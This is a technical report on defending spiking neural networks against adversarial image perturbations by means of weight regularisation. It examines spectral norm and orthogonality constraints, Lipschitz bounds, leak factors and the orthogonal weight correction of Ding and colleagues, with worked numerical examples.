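# Weight regularisation as a defence against adversarial perturbations in spiking neural networks

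## Spiking networks, adversarial perturbations and weight regularisers

A spiking neural network is an artificial neural network whose neurons exchange binary pulses, or spikes, over a series of time steps, imitating the signalling of biological neurons. On neuromorphic chips, which process spikes directly, it can use less energy than a conventional network, whose units exchange real numbers. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, that can make either kind of network assign the wrong class.

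Weight regularisation is one family of defences. It constrains the synaptic weights, which set the strength of each connection, during training so that each layer amplifies a perturbation less. *SNN-RAT* (Ding, Bu and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea from conventional networks to spiking ones and combined it with adversarial training, which uses images that an attack has already perturbed.

### The neuron and its input

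Most of this work uses the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The neuron adds its weighted input to a running total, the membrane potential, part of which leaks away at each step. When the total exceeds a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and resets to zero. In the notation of Ding and colleagues, a layer l with weight matrix Wˡ goes through three operations at every time step t:

mˡ(t⁻) = mˡ(t−1) + Wˡ sˡ⁻¹(t)  (integration)

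sˡ(t) = H(mˡ(t⁻) − θ)  (threshold)

mˡ(t) = λ mˡ(t⁻) (1 − sˡ(t))  (reset and leak)

Here m holds the membrane potentials, s holds the spikes (each 0 or 1), and θ is the threshold. H is the step function, which is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. The leak factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ makes the potentials decay faster.

A spiking network has to convert an image's pixel values into spikes. In direct coding, the first layer receives the same analogue pixel values at every time step, and its neurons turn them into spikes. Poisson coding instead converts each pixel into a random spike train whose rate follows the pixel's brightness. Ding and colleagues use direct coding, which earlier work had found to be more fragile than Poisson coding.

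A small change in input can delay a neuron's spike. For example, a neuron with a leak factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 1 receives a constant input of 1 through a single weight of 0.6. Its potential reaches 0.6 at the first step and decays to 0.3, then reaches 0.9 at the second and decays to 0.45. At the third step it reaches 1.05 and the neuron fires. If the input is 0.95 instead, the potential reaches only 0.9975 at the third step, and the neuron fires one step later.

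| Step | Weight 0.6, input 1 | Weight 0.6, input 0.95 | Weight 0.3, input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.05 (spike) | 0.9975 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.069 (spike) | 0.5625 |

Over eight steps, the neuron fires at steps 3 and 6 with the full input and at steps 4 and 8 with the dimmer one. The spike count is two for both inputs, but the spike trains differ at four of the eight steps. Time-to-first-spike coding, which represents a value by when a neuron first fires, therefore gives the two inputs different values.

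Halving the weight to 0.3 removes the sensitivity but also makes the neuron useless. Its potential rises towards a ceiling of 0.6 and never reaches the threshold, so no perturbation of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 can make it spike, and it passes no information to later layers. Every constraint on the weights carries this risk. If it shrinks them too far, the network becomes harder to disturb but loses clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unperturbed test inputs.

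### How an attacker finds a perturbation

Training a network requires the gradient of the loss (the measure of the network's error) with respect to the weights, and attacking it requires the gradient with respect to the pixels. The step function H has no useful gradient because its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. In the example, raising the input from 0.95 by about 0.0024 would bring the spike forward to step 3, but the true derivative at 0.9975 is zero. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) covers the usual solution, a surrogate gradient. The forward pass keeps the real spikes, while the backward pass replaces the derivative of H with that of a smooth function. The surrogate can be chosen freely, so an attack can also fail merely because it used a poor one, which is a form of gradient masking.

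With a gradient in hand, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage within a limit:

maximise L(f(x + δ; W), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where f is the network, x the image, y its true label and L the loss. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. In most of the work on spiking networks it caps the change to any single pixel, often at 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of the 255 in an ordinary digital image.

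The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in one step, moving each pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

It comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who blamed the fragility of conventional networks mainly on their linear behaviour. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be large when there are thousands of pixels. The single-input neuron above needed a change of nearly 0.05 to delay its spike, more than the 8/255 (about 0.031) allowed. A neuron with many inputs can need a far smaller change per pixel.

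Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α, projecting the image back into the permitted range around the original after each step. Ding and colleagues take seven steps of 0.01. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, four steps are enough to reach the edge of the range, and the remaining three search along it.

Robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs that a named attack has perturbed within a stated budget. The figure means little unless both are given. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, an undefended spiking version of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, classified 93.06% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 12.78% under FGSM and 0.04% under PGD.

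*Lipschitz Thinking*, a recent tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives a stricter definition. An input counts only if the network classifies it correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. A failed attack does not prove that no successful one exists, so accuracy under any given attack is an upper bound on accuracy under this definition. At a budget of zero, the stricter accuracy equals clean accuracy.

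### What a weight matrix does to a perturbation

A weight matrix stretches some directions of its input and shrinks others. Its singular values are the stretching factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions, and the largest of them is the spectral norm:

σ(W) = max over ξ ≠ 0 of ‖Wξ‖₂ / ‖ξ‖₂

A matrix with 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere lengthens a perturbation of 0.1 along the first axis to 0.2 and shortens one along the second axis to 0.05. Its spectral norm is 2, the largest factor by which it can lengthen any perturbation. An attacker will look for the first axis because perturbations along it grow the most.

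The Lipschitz constant extends the same idea to a whole function. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if ‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ L‖u − v‖₂ for every pair of inputs u and v. For a linear layer, the smallest such L is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), explains that these constants multiply when functions are applied in sequence. Ten layers that each double a perturbation could therefore multiply it by 1,024 in the worst case. If every singular value of a layer's weight matrix is 1, the layer lengthens no perturbation. Such a matrix is called orthogonal if it is square and semi-orthogonal if it is rectangular.

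How much a small Lipschitz constant helps depends on the network's confidence. In a conventional classifier whose score function has a known constant L, no perturbation shorter than the gap between the top two class scores, divided by √2·L, can change the prediction. Brau and colleagues build their tutorial on this result. Lowering L by halving all the output scores also halves the gap, so, as *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) points out, it changes neither the predictions nor the vulnerability.

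Halving the weight of the spiking neuron above stops it from firing, because its threshold stays the same. In a conventional network without bias terms, built from ReLU units (which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero), halving the weights of one layer would only halve every later value. The threshold also means that a spiking layer has no Lipschitz constant in the ordinary sense, since an arbitrarily small rise in potential can turn a 0 into a 1. Ding and colleagues therefore use a spiking Lipschitz constant, which measures only how much the weights can amplify a difference between two spike vectors.

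### Where the constraint came from

The layer-by-layer analysis goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), one of the first papers on adversarial examples. They bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, by the layer's largest singular value. The eight bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. They noted that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would rule them out. They suggested penalising the bounds during training but gave no algorithm for doing so.

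The two broad ways to act on that suggestion are penalties and corrections. A penalty adds a term to the loss, so that each training step balances classification error against the size of the penalised quantity. A correction leaves the loss unchanged and uses a second formula to adjust the weights directly after each ordinary optimiser step.

In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) used the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², which measures how far a weight matrix W is from orthogonal. Here I is the identity matrix and β sets the penalty's strength. Minimising the penalty fully after every training step would have taken too much computation, so they corrected the weights with a single descent step on it after each main update. This was enough to bring the singular values close to 1.

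The full method, which combines an orthogonality constraint with a change to how the network adds its branches together, did not reduce clean accuracy, which rose from 95.63% to 96.28% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under a perturbation about 1% as long as the image vector rose from 44.62% to 55.41%. With the orthogonality constraint alone, accuracy at the largest perturbation fell below that of the undefended network on both datasets (61.38% against 67.21% on CIFAR-10). The tests used only FGSM, so they do not show how the networks would perform against an iterated attack.

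In the same year, Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added a true penalty to the loss, (λ/2) Σ σ(Wˡ)², where λ now sets the strength of the penalty and the sum runs over the layers. They estimated each spectral norm with one round of power iteration, which multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose until it lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. They aimed to improve accuracy on new data rather than defend against attacks, but their comparison with weight decay is relevant to both goals. Weight decay penalises the sum of all the squared singular values, so it shrinks every direction and may discard information about the input. The spectral norm penalty acts only on the largest singular value, so in the diagonal matrix above it would lower the 2 and leave the 0.5 unchanged.

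None of these methods fixes the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) explains that most methods work layer by layer because computing that constant exactly is NP-hard. The product of the layer norms can greatly overestimate it. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) reports products between 10¹² and 10²³ for its networks, while the largest gradients measured on data, which give a lower bound on the constant, stayed below 10. The paper also reports that most implementations ignored batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations and so changes the effective weights. In addition, a penalty or a truncated correction does not hold each layer exactly at its target. For a strict bound, Brau and colleagues use layers whose construction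 guarantees that the weights meet the target, or optimisers that keep the weight matrices orthogonal.

Work on this defence moved from conventional networks to quantised ones, which store values at low precision, and then to spiking ones. According to *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020), Lin and colleagues applied the orthogonality penalty to quantised networks in 2019 after finding them especially vulnerable to attack. A spike is the extreme case of low precision because it carries only one bit.

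### What counts as a weight regulariser

In this report, a weight regulariser is a penalty or correction that depends only on the weights, so computing it requires no input images. Examples are orthogonality and spectral norm penalties, weight decay, the removal of small weights, and a rule that fixes the sign of each weight. Designers often combine weight regularisers with adversarial training, which is not itself one.

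The review by Luo and colleagues also distinguishes weight regularisation from gradient and activation regularisation. A gradient regulariser penalises the slope of the loss with respect to the input. Finlay and colleagues, for example, add a term proportional to the largest gradient norm in each batch of training images. Such a penalty acts on the sensitivity of the whole network, including normalisation layers, but only at the images it samples. A bound on the weights covers every possible input, but it is loose, as Finlay and colleagues' measurements show.

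In spiking networks, a regulariser can also act on the membrane potential. *MPD-SGR* (2025) regularises the surrogate gradient through the distribution of membrane potentials. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, argue that neurons close to their threshold are what limits robustness, since a small disturbance can flip them, and they make firing probabilistic to make a flip less likely. The neuron at 0.9975 is one of these. A weight regulariser can move it away from the threshold only by changing the weight of 0.6, which also changes the neuron's response to every other input, whereas a regulariser of membrane potentials can penalise the gap of 0.0025 directly.

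## Deciding which property of the weights to constrain

Suppose a network processes a clean image and then a perturbed copy. At time step t, the spikes entering a layer differ between the two runs by a vector Δs(t). Its entries are 1 where only the clean run has a spike, −1 where only the perturbed run has one, and 0 where the runs agree. Integration is linear, so the inputs to the layer's membrane potentials differ by WΔs(t), where W is the layer's weight matrix. The threshold then turns the difference in potentials into missing, extra or delayed spikes, which enter the next layer.

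The weights control the linear step directly, but they affect the threshold step only through the values of the potentials. Which property of W to constrain depends on how one measures the difference between the two runs, and the published analyses use different measures.

### The spiking Lipschitz constant and the spectral norm

Ding and colleagues use the spike train distance. For two records S and S̃ of the same layer over T time steps, its square is

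D(S, S̃)² = Σₜ ‖s(t) − s̃(t)‖₂²

Since every entry is 0 or 1, the squared distance is the number of entries where the records differ. For the two spike trains of the example neuron in the previous section, it is 4, while an older measure, the distance between average firing rates, is 0.

Their Theorem 1 relates the distance after layer l to the distance before it:

D(Sˡ, S̃ˡ)² ≤ (Λˡ/θ)² · D(Sˡ⁻¹, S̃ˡ⁻¹)² + Γˡ

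Here Γˡ is an additive term, and Λˡ is the spiking Lipschitz constant:

Λˡ = max ‖Wˡs‖₂ / ‖s‖₂ over all s ≠ 0 with entries −1, 0 or 1

The threshold θ matters as much as the weights. Lowering θ from 1 to 0.5 while holding Λ at 1 raises the factor (Λ/θ)² from 1 to 4. Ding and colleagues set θ to 1, so their networks need a target only for the weights.

The spectral norm is the same maximum taken over all real vectors. A maximum over a smaller set cannot be larger, so Λ is at most σ(W), which is their Proposition 1. Take a single neuron with W = [3, 1]. Apart from a change of overall sign, only four spike differences are possible:

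| Difference s | ‖Ws‖₂ | ‖s‖₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The spiking constant is therefore 3. The spectral norm is √10, or about 3.16, but only a difference proportional to (3, 1) attains it, and no pair of spike vectors can produce that difference. The gap can widen with more inputs, though slowly. For a neuron with 1,000 weights of 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, the spiking constant is about 1.95 and the spectral norm about 2.74.

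Computing Λ by enumeration is infeasible for realistic layers, because even 100 inputs allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ difference vectors. The spectral norm σ(W) takes little compute to estimate, so Ding and colleagues use it as a substitute for Λ and push it towards 1 with the orthogonal update described in the next section.

The theorem assumes binary inputs, so it does not cover the first layer under direct coding, where an attacker can choose a perturbation proportional to (3, 1). If each pixel can change by at most ε, the sign-based step of FGSM is stronger. It changes the neuron's input by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 4ε here. A first-layer neuron that receives a 3 × 3 patch in three colours has 27 weights. If their squares sum to 1, as in any row of a matrix with orthonormal rows, their absolute values can sum to as much as √27, or about 5.2. With ε = 8/255, the attack could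 then change the input by about 0.16 at every time step, compared with a threshold of 1.

### Why Theorem 1 certifies nothing

The additive term in the theorem is

Γˡ = (Nˡ T(T+1) / λ) · [γˡ/θ + (γˡ/θ)²]

where Nˡ is the number of neurons in the layer and λ the leak factor. The quantity γˡ is built from the largest input that any pattern of spikes can deliver to a single neuron in one time step. In Proposition 2, Ding and colleagues show that γˡ is at most 2√n · σ(Wˡ), where n is the number of inputs, so lowering the spectral norm also lowers a ceiling on Γ. They concede that they derived Γ with a "very loose constraint", and they concentrate on Λ because Γ is only added.

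The paper does not include a calculation of how loose the bound is, but the printed formula is enough to work this out. Two binary records of N neurons over T steps have NT entries each, so their squared distance is at most NT for any weights. The theorem therefore adds information only if its right-hand side is less than NT.

Consider a layer without bias terms in which at least one neuron can fire. That neuron starts at zero and has to reach θ within T steps, so some pattern of spikes must be able to deliver at least θ/T in a single step. Hence γ/θ is at least 1/T. Since λ is at most 1,

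Γ ≥ N T(T+1) · (1/T + 1/T²) = N(T+1)²/T > NT

At T = 8, Γ is at least 10.1N, which exceeds the ceiling of 8N. This minimum is the most favourable case, in which a neuron needs the largest possible input at all eight steps to fire once. For the single neuron with weight 0.6 and leak factor 0.5, the printed formula gives a Γ of about 380, while the ceiling is 8.

The inequality is therefore true for every such layer, but it would still hold without the term containing Λ. It cannot be used to certify that any perturbation is harmless. The dependence on λ is also odd, because Γ grows without limit as λ approaches zero, even though a neuron that retains nothing between steps still cannot change more than T of its entries.

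A sharper proof could shrink Γ but not remove it. Take 1,000 neurons with a threshold of 1 over a single time step. Each has its own input with weight 0.9994, which fires in both the clean and perturbed runs. All of them also share one input with weight 0.001, which fires only in the perturbed run. The spectral norm of this layer is 0.9999. That one extra spike raises every potential from 0.9994 to 1.0004, so all 1,000 neurons fire in the perturbed run and none fire in the clean run.

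The layer is contrived, but it shows the weakness of constraining the spectral norm. A small spectral norm limits how far the potentials move, here only 0.001 each, but not how many of them lie within that distance of the threshold.

The case for the spectral norm therefore depends on experiments. In a regularised WideResNet-16, a residual image classifier, Ding and colleagues found that the singular values clustered around 1. They also found that the perturbation distance after each layer was consistently smaller than in the undefended network, at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They used a shared random seed and reported no error bars, so the size of the reduction is less certain than its direction.

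### How leak and weights combine

Spike counts hide small changes in potential until one of them crosses the threshold. Ding, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks*, follow the potentials themselves. Let e(t) be the difference between a layer's clean and perturbed potentials before any reset at step t. Subtracting the neuron equations for the two runs gives

e(t) = λ e(t−1) + WΔs(t), with e(0) = 0

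This is exact until a neuron fires in either run. After that, a reset adds another term, which they drop to get a smooth measure of the perturbation.

The simplified dynamics describe how the difference in potential builds up before a spike changes, but they leave out the jump when one does. The neuron with weight 0.6 shows this. Its two inputs, 1 and 0.95, differ by 0.05, which adds 0.03 to the difference in potential at each step. With a leak factor of 0.5, the formula gives 0.03, 0.045 and 0.0525 for the first three steps, matching the potentials in the earlier table. At the fourth step it gives 0.056, but the actual difference is −0.469, more than eight times as large and of the opposite sign, because the clean neuron has just fired and reset while the other has not.

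If the input difference WΔs is a constant J, as it is in the first layer under direct coding, the recursion has a closed form:

e(t) = J · (1 − λᵗ)/(1 − λ)

For differences that vary over time, the same factor gives a bound. Each potential is a weighted sum of past input differences with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on, and a standard inequality for such sums yields

‖e‖ ≤ σ(W) · (1 − λᵀ)/(1 − λ) · ‖Δs‖

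where each norm is the square root of the sum of squares over all neurons and time steps. For λ = 1, the leak factor's contribution is simply T.

| Leak factor λ | (1 − λᵀ)/(1 − λ) at T = 8 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.99 |
| 0.9 | 5.70 |
| 0.99 | 7.73 |
| 1 | 8 |

Theorem 3.1 of Ding, Pan and colleagues gives a different gain, σ(W) · √(1/(1−λ)), which is too small for some leak factors λ. With a spectral norm of 1, a constant difference over eight steps and λ = 0.5, the actual ratio of ‖e‖ to ‖Δs‖ can reach 1.78, while the stated gain is 1.41. With λ = 0.9, the values are 3.91 and 3.16. The proof omits the cross terms when it squares a sum. The error is harmless at λ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, because the stated gain of 10 is above the valid gain of 7.73.

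The effect of a spectral norm of 1 therefore depends on the leak. Over eight steps, differences in potential can grow almost eightfold when the leak is slow (λ = 0.99), but only about twofold when half the potential leaks away at each step. Holding the total gain at 1 with λ = 0.99 would require a spectral norm of about 0.13.

A faster leak cannot replace smaller weights without also affecting the clean signal, which passes through the same filter. In the first layer under direct coding, both the image and the perturbation are constant over time, so the leak scales them equally. A neuron with a threshold of 1 and a single constant input of 1 needs a weight above 0.50 to fire within eight steps at λ = 0.5, but only 0.13 at λ = 0.99. In both cases, the neuron just reaches its threshold when the weight times the leak factor's contribution is 1. Ding, Pan and colleagues address this by letting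 training adjust the leak at each step. Their method modifies the neuron, so it belongs with the alternatives to weight constraints.

### Bounds that count whole spikes

The spike train distance grows with the number of shifted spikes. If one run repeats another with every spike a step late, the distance can be large even though the two runs carry almost the same signal. Moser and Lunglmayr (2024), in *Spiking Neural Networks in the Alexiewicz Topology*, look for a measure without this defect. They treat a spike train as a sequence of amplitudes aⱼ at times tⱼ and assign it the norm

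‖η‖ = maxₙ | Σⱼ≤ₙ aⱼ e^(−α(tₙ − tⱼ)) |

where α is the leak rate in continuous time. This leaky version of the Alexiewicz norm is the highest absolute potential that the train would produce in a neuron that never fired. For the example neuron's two spike trains, the difference is +1 at step 3, −1 at step 4, +1 at step 6 and −1 at step 8. Without leak, the running sum only alternates between 1 and 0. The norm is therefore 1, and it would stay 1 if the pattern continued for a thousand steps.

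In this norm, a spiking neuron works like rounding, in that its output differs from its weighted input by less than one threshold. Two outputs can therefore differ by at most the difference between the inputs plus two thresholds, however long the spike trains are. The additive term in Theorem 1, by contrast, grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Moser and Lunglmayr add that an error on the order of the threshold is unavoidable because thresholding is discontinuous.

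These guarantees hold for a neuron unlike the one in most image classifiers. It can emit negative spikes, and when its potential reaches 2.7 times the threshold, it emits a single spike of size 2 and keeps the remaining 0.7. Moser and Lunglmayr call this reset rule reset-to-mod. They simulated trains of 50 spikes under three reset rules and found that only reset-to-mod guaranteed the rounding bound. The neuron of Ding and colleagues, which resets to zero and sends only 0 or 1, has no such guarantee.

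For an added perturbation ν, the bound for one neuron is

‖LIF(η + ν) − LIF(η)‖ ≤ g · ⌈‖ν‖/θ⌉ · θ

where LIF is the map from input train to output train and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up to a whole number. The factor g is 1 without leak but between 2 and 3 with any finite leak. A tiny leak can lower a potential from exactly two thresholds to just under two, so that the neuron loses a whole spike. Leak therefore does not always calm a neuron.

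To extend the bound to a network, Moser and Lunglmayr replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply by g and round up after each layer. The resulting bound can be very pessimistic for orthogonal weights. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.1 or −0.1 can be orthogonal, with every singular value equal to 1, yet the absolute values of the weights into each neuron sum to 10. Suppose the threshold is 1, there is no leak, and every input is perturbed by 0.01. Rounding up turns each 0.01 into 1, so the bound is 10 spikes after one layer and 100 after two. With leak, the bound after two layers rises to between 400 and 900.

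To tighten this bound, a designer would limit the sum of absolute weights into each neuron. An orthogonality constraint limits that sum only to √n for n inputs. Even with smaller sums, rounding keeps the bound at one spike or more for any neuron connected to a perturbed input.

### Stability against random changes

Worst-case bounds assume that the weights and the perturbation combine to change the output as much as possible. *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, by Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025), analyses the average case instead, for wide networks with n neurons per layer and random weights of variance 1/n. The spikes take the values −1 and 1, the neurons have no leak, and each reset subtracts the threshold. If n is large enough, then with high probability over the weights, changing up to about √n of the input's coordinates does not change the predicted class.

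The proof starts from a single neuron. If a fraction ν of a static input's coordinates flip, the chance that the neuron's output at step t differs is at most

C(1 + θ) t² √ν

for some constant C. They then follow the number of differing neurons from layer to layer. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. In the version for two classes, ν appears with an exponent of 1/2^(2L+1) for L layers, which is 1/32 for two layers. At a width of 10,000 and the largest ν that the result allows, the factor meant to be small is still about 0.84, and a logarithmic factor multiplies it by 28. The result describes a trend at extreme widths rather than a usable bound for a particular network.

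The experiments are more encouraging. Araya and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST, which contains 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and flipped each input component with probabilities of up to 1/28. Training made the networks' predictions less sensitive to these flips than those of random networks. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10.

These flips were random. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs and weights of 0.01 or −0.01, the typical size at that width. Flipping 100 inputs at random typically changes its weighted sum by about 0.2, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who picks 100 inputs whose changes all have the same sign can change the sum by 2. Araya and colleagues leave adversarial robustness to future work, and their bounds contain no weight norm. They do give designers a scale for the initial weights, but even that scale misses the usual target of a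 spectral norm of 1, since a large square matrix of independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/n has a spectral norm near 2.

The orthogonal matrix with entries of ±0.1 shows how much the recommendations differ. The values below assume a threshold of 1, eight time steps and, where leak matters, a leak factor of 0.9.

| Analysis | What it measures | Property to control | Value for the ±0.1 matrix |
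|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues (2022) | Number of changed spike entries | Spectral norm divided by threshold | 1 |
| Ding, Pan and colleagues (2024) | Change in membrane potential, ignoring resets | Spectral norm times the leak factor's contribution | 5.70 |
| Moser and Lunglmayr | Largest running difference between spike trains | Largest sum of absolute weights into a neuron | 10 |
| Araya and colleagues | Chance that random flips change the class | Variance of the initial weights | 0.01, equal to 1/n |

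For hidden layers, the spectral norm is the most practical property to constrain. It takes little computation to estimate, it limits the growth of membrane potentials at each step, and it has some experimental support in spiking networks. The limit on the norm should scale with the firing threshold, and a designer comparing two networks should also compare their leak factors. The first layer differs when the attacker has a per-pixel budget and the network uses direct coding, because the sum of a neuron's absolute weights then gives the exact worst-case change in its input.

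### What a weight constraint can reach

An attacker who works with gradients sees the weights as one factor among several. *MPD-SGR* starts from a bound on the increase in loss that a perturbation δ causes:

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ Σᵢ |δᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ| + r(δ, x)

where the sum runs over the pixels and r is the error of the linear approximation. With a budget of ε per pixel, the sum is at most ε times the sum of the absolute input gradients.

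Expanding the input gradient through the layers and time steps, and building on earlier work by Xu and colleagues, the paper separates three kinds of factor:

- powers of the leak factor, which carry the perturbation from one time step to the next;
- the product of the weight matrices along the path from input to output;
- the product of the surrogate derivatives, one for each neuron on that path.

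Because the factors multiply, reducing any one of them lowers the gradient. *MPD-SGR* classifies Ding and colleagues' regulariser as acting on the weight factor, and methods that adapt the leak as acting on the leak factor. It proposes reducing the surrogate derivatives instead.

The surrogate derivative in the paper is a triangular function of the membrane potential. It peaks when the potential equals the threshold and falls to zero at a distance that the designer chooses. If the threshold and the distance are both 1, the surrogate derivative equals the potential for potentials between 0 and 1. On a path through three neurons with weights of 0.6, the product of the weights is 0.216 whatever the potentials are. The product of the surrogate derivatives is 0.99 if all three potentials are 0.9975 and 0.027 if all three are 0.3. The attacker's gradient along this path is therefore about 37 times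 larger in the first case, although the weights are identical.

The surrogate factor is an imperfect measure of stability because the three factors make up the gradient that the attacker computes, not the network's actual response. Moving potentials away from the threshold makes real spike changes less likely, but a small surrogate derivative can also be a case of gradient masking. Weights are less ambiguous because they carry the perturbation forward through the network as well as the gradient back.

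Batch normalisation limits the effect of constraints on the stored weights because it changes the effective weights. *MPD-SGR* models the potentials that a normalised layer produces during training as a bell curve whose mean and spread depend on the normalisation's learned parameters, the threshold and the leak, but not on the weights. Doubling every weight in such a layer would double the spectral norm of the stored matrix, but the normalisation would cancel the increase and leave the potentials unchanged. Ding and colleagues also use batch normalisation, so a singular value of 1 in their stored weights may not be 1 in the map that a perturbation passes through.

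## Training with orthogonal weight regularisation

To push the spectral norm of each layer towards 1, Ding and colleagues add a correction after every ordinary training step:

1. Run a batch of images through the network, compute the gradient of the loss with a surrogate derivative, and let the optimiser change the weights as usual.
2. Write the weights of each layer as a matrix W. A fully connected layer already has this form. A convolutional layer has a k × k kernel for every pair of input and output channels, so reshape its weights into one row per output channel, with k² entries for each input channel.
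3. Replace W with W − β(WWᵀW − W) and restore the original shape.

For example, a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels becomes a 64 × 576 matrix. The constant β sets the strength of the correction. Ding and colleagues use 0.001 for VGG-11 and 0.004 for WideResNet-16, with eight time steps and a firing threshold of 1.

The formula comes from Cisse and colleagues, who derived it as one descent step on the orthogonality penalty. They applied it only to the hidden layers and used weight decay on the last layer, which controlled the overall Lipschitz constant. Ding and colleagues apply the formula to every layer, and in the experiments that isolate the regulariser, they use it instead of weight decay.

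Many papers instead add the penalty λ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss. *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?* (Bansal, Chen and Wang, 2018) gives its gradient as 4λW(WᵀW − I), so β corresponds to 4λ times the learning rate under plain gradient descent. The penalty therefore weakens as the learning rate falls, unlike a correction with a fixed β.

### The effect on singular values

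Any matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and Σ holds the singular values. Since WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ, the correction leaves the directions alone and changes each singular value s separately:

s → s − β(s³ − s)

Values above 1 fall and values between 0 and 1 rise. The table shows the effect of the correction without any influence from the loss.

| Starting value | After one update, β = 0.004 | Updates to come within 0.1 of 1, β = 0.004 | Same, β = 0.001 |
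|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.976 | about 180 | about 730 |
| 0.5 | 0.5015 | about 320 | about 1,270 |
| 0.01 | 0.01004 | about 1,330 | about 5,330 |
| 0 | 0 | never | never |

When a singular value is close to 1, each update multiplies its deviation from 1 by about 1 − 2β. The deviation halves in about 87 updates at β = 0.004 and 347 at β = 0.001. With batches of 64 images, one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 782 updates, so even at β = 0.001 the deviation halves more than twice per pass.

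During training, the classification loss counteracts the regularisation. To hold a singular value at 1.5, the optimiser would have to raise it by 0.0075 per update at β = 0.004, or by about 0.0019 at β = 0.001. If the learning rate falls late in training, the optimiser's updates shrink and the singular values settle closer to 1.

The correction fails only for singular values above √(1 + 2/β), which is about 22 at β = 0.004 and 45 at β = 0.001. It overshoots so far that these values grow in magnitude.

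Ding and colleagues call the update a projection onto matrices with WᵀW = I, but one update moves the weights only a small part of the way there. Brau and colleagues point out that repeating such updates with the right step size is an algorithm for projecting onto the orthogonal matrices. At β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.5 moves to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four updates. The published settings are 125 and 500 times smaller, so they depend on thousands of training steps for the same effect.

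The condition WᵀW = I is also impossible for a matrix with more columns than rows. For the 64 × 576 matrix, WᵀW has rank 64 at most, while the 576 × 576 identity has rank 576. Bansal and colleagues call the penalty flawed for this reason. The flaw does not affect the update, because ‖WᵀW − I‖² always exceeds ‖WWᵀ − I‖² by 512 here, so the two have the same gradient. The correction therefore pulls the 64 rows towards unit length and right angles to one another, which moves all 64 non-zero singular values towards 1.

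### Why weak directions are raised

Ding and colleagues chose this regulariser because spiking networks often suffer from vanishing gradients. The backward pass multiplies the error signal by Wᵀ at every layer. If the weights in each of ten layers halve the signal, less than a thousandth of it reaches the first layer. When the rows of W are orthonormal, multiplying by Wᵀ preserves the length of every vector, although the surrogate derivatives can still shrink the signal.

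The spectral norm penalty of Yoshida and Miyato acts only on the largest singular value, so it leaves weak directions unchanged. Its gradient is λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and u₁ and v₁ are the corresponding output and input directions. With their λ of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, one plain gradient step lowers σ₁ from 2 to 1.998.

The spectral norm penalty is smallest at zero, so only the classification loss stops it from shrinking the weights indefinitely. This shrinkage matters more in a spiking network, where neurons with small weights stop firing. The orthogonal correction counteracts it by pulling the weight matrix's singular values towards 1.

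Raising small singular values makes the layer less robust in those directions, since an increase from 0.5 to 1 doubles the effect of any perturbation along that direction. Lowering only the singular values above 1 would give the same worst-case bound for the layer without strengthening the weak directions. The argument for full orthogonality is therefore that it helps training and preserves information about the input.

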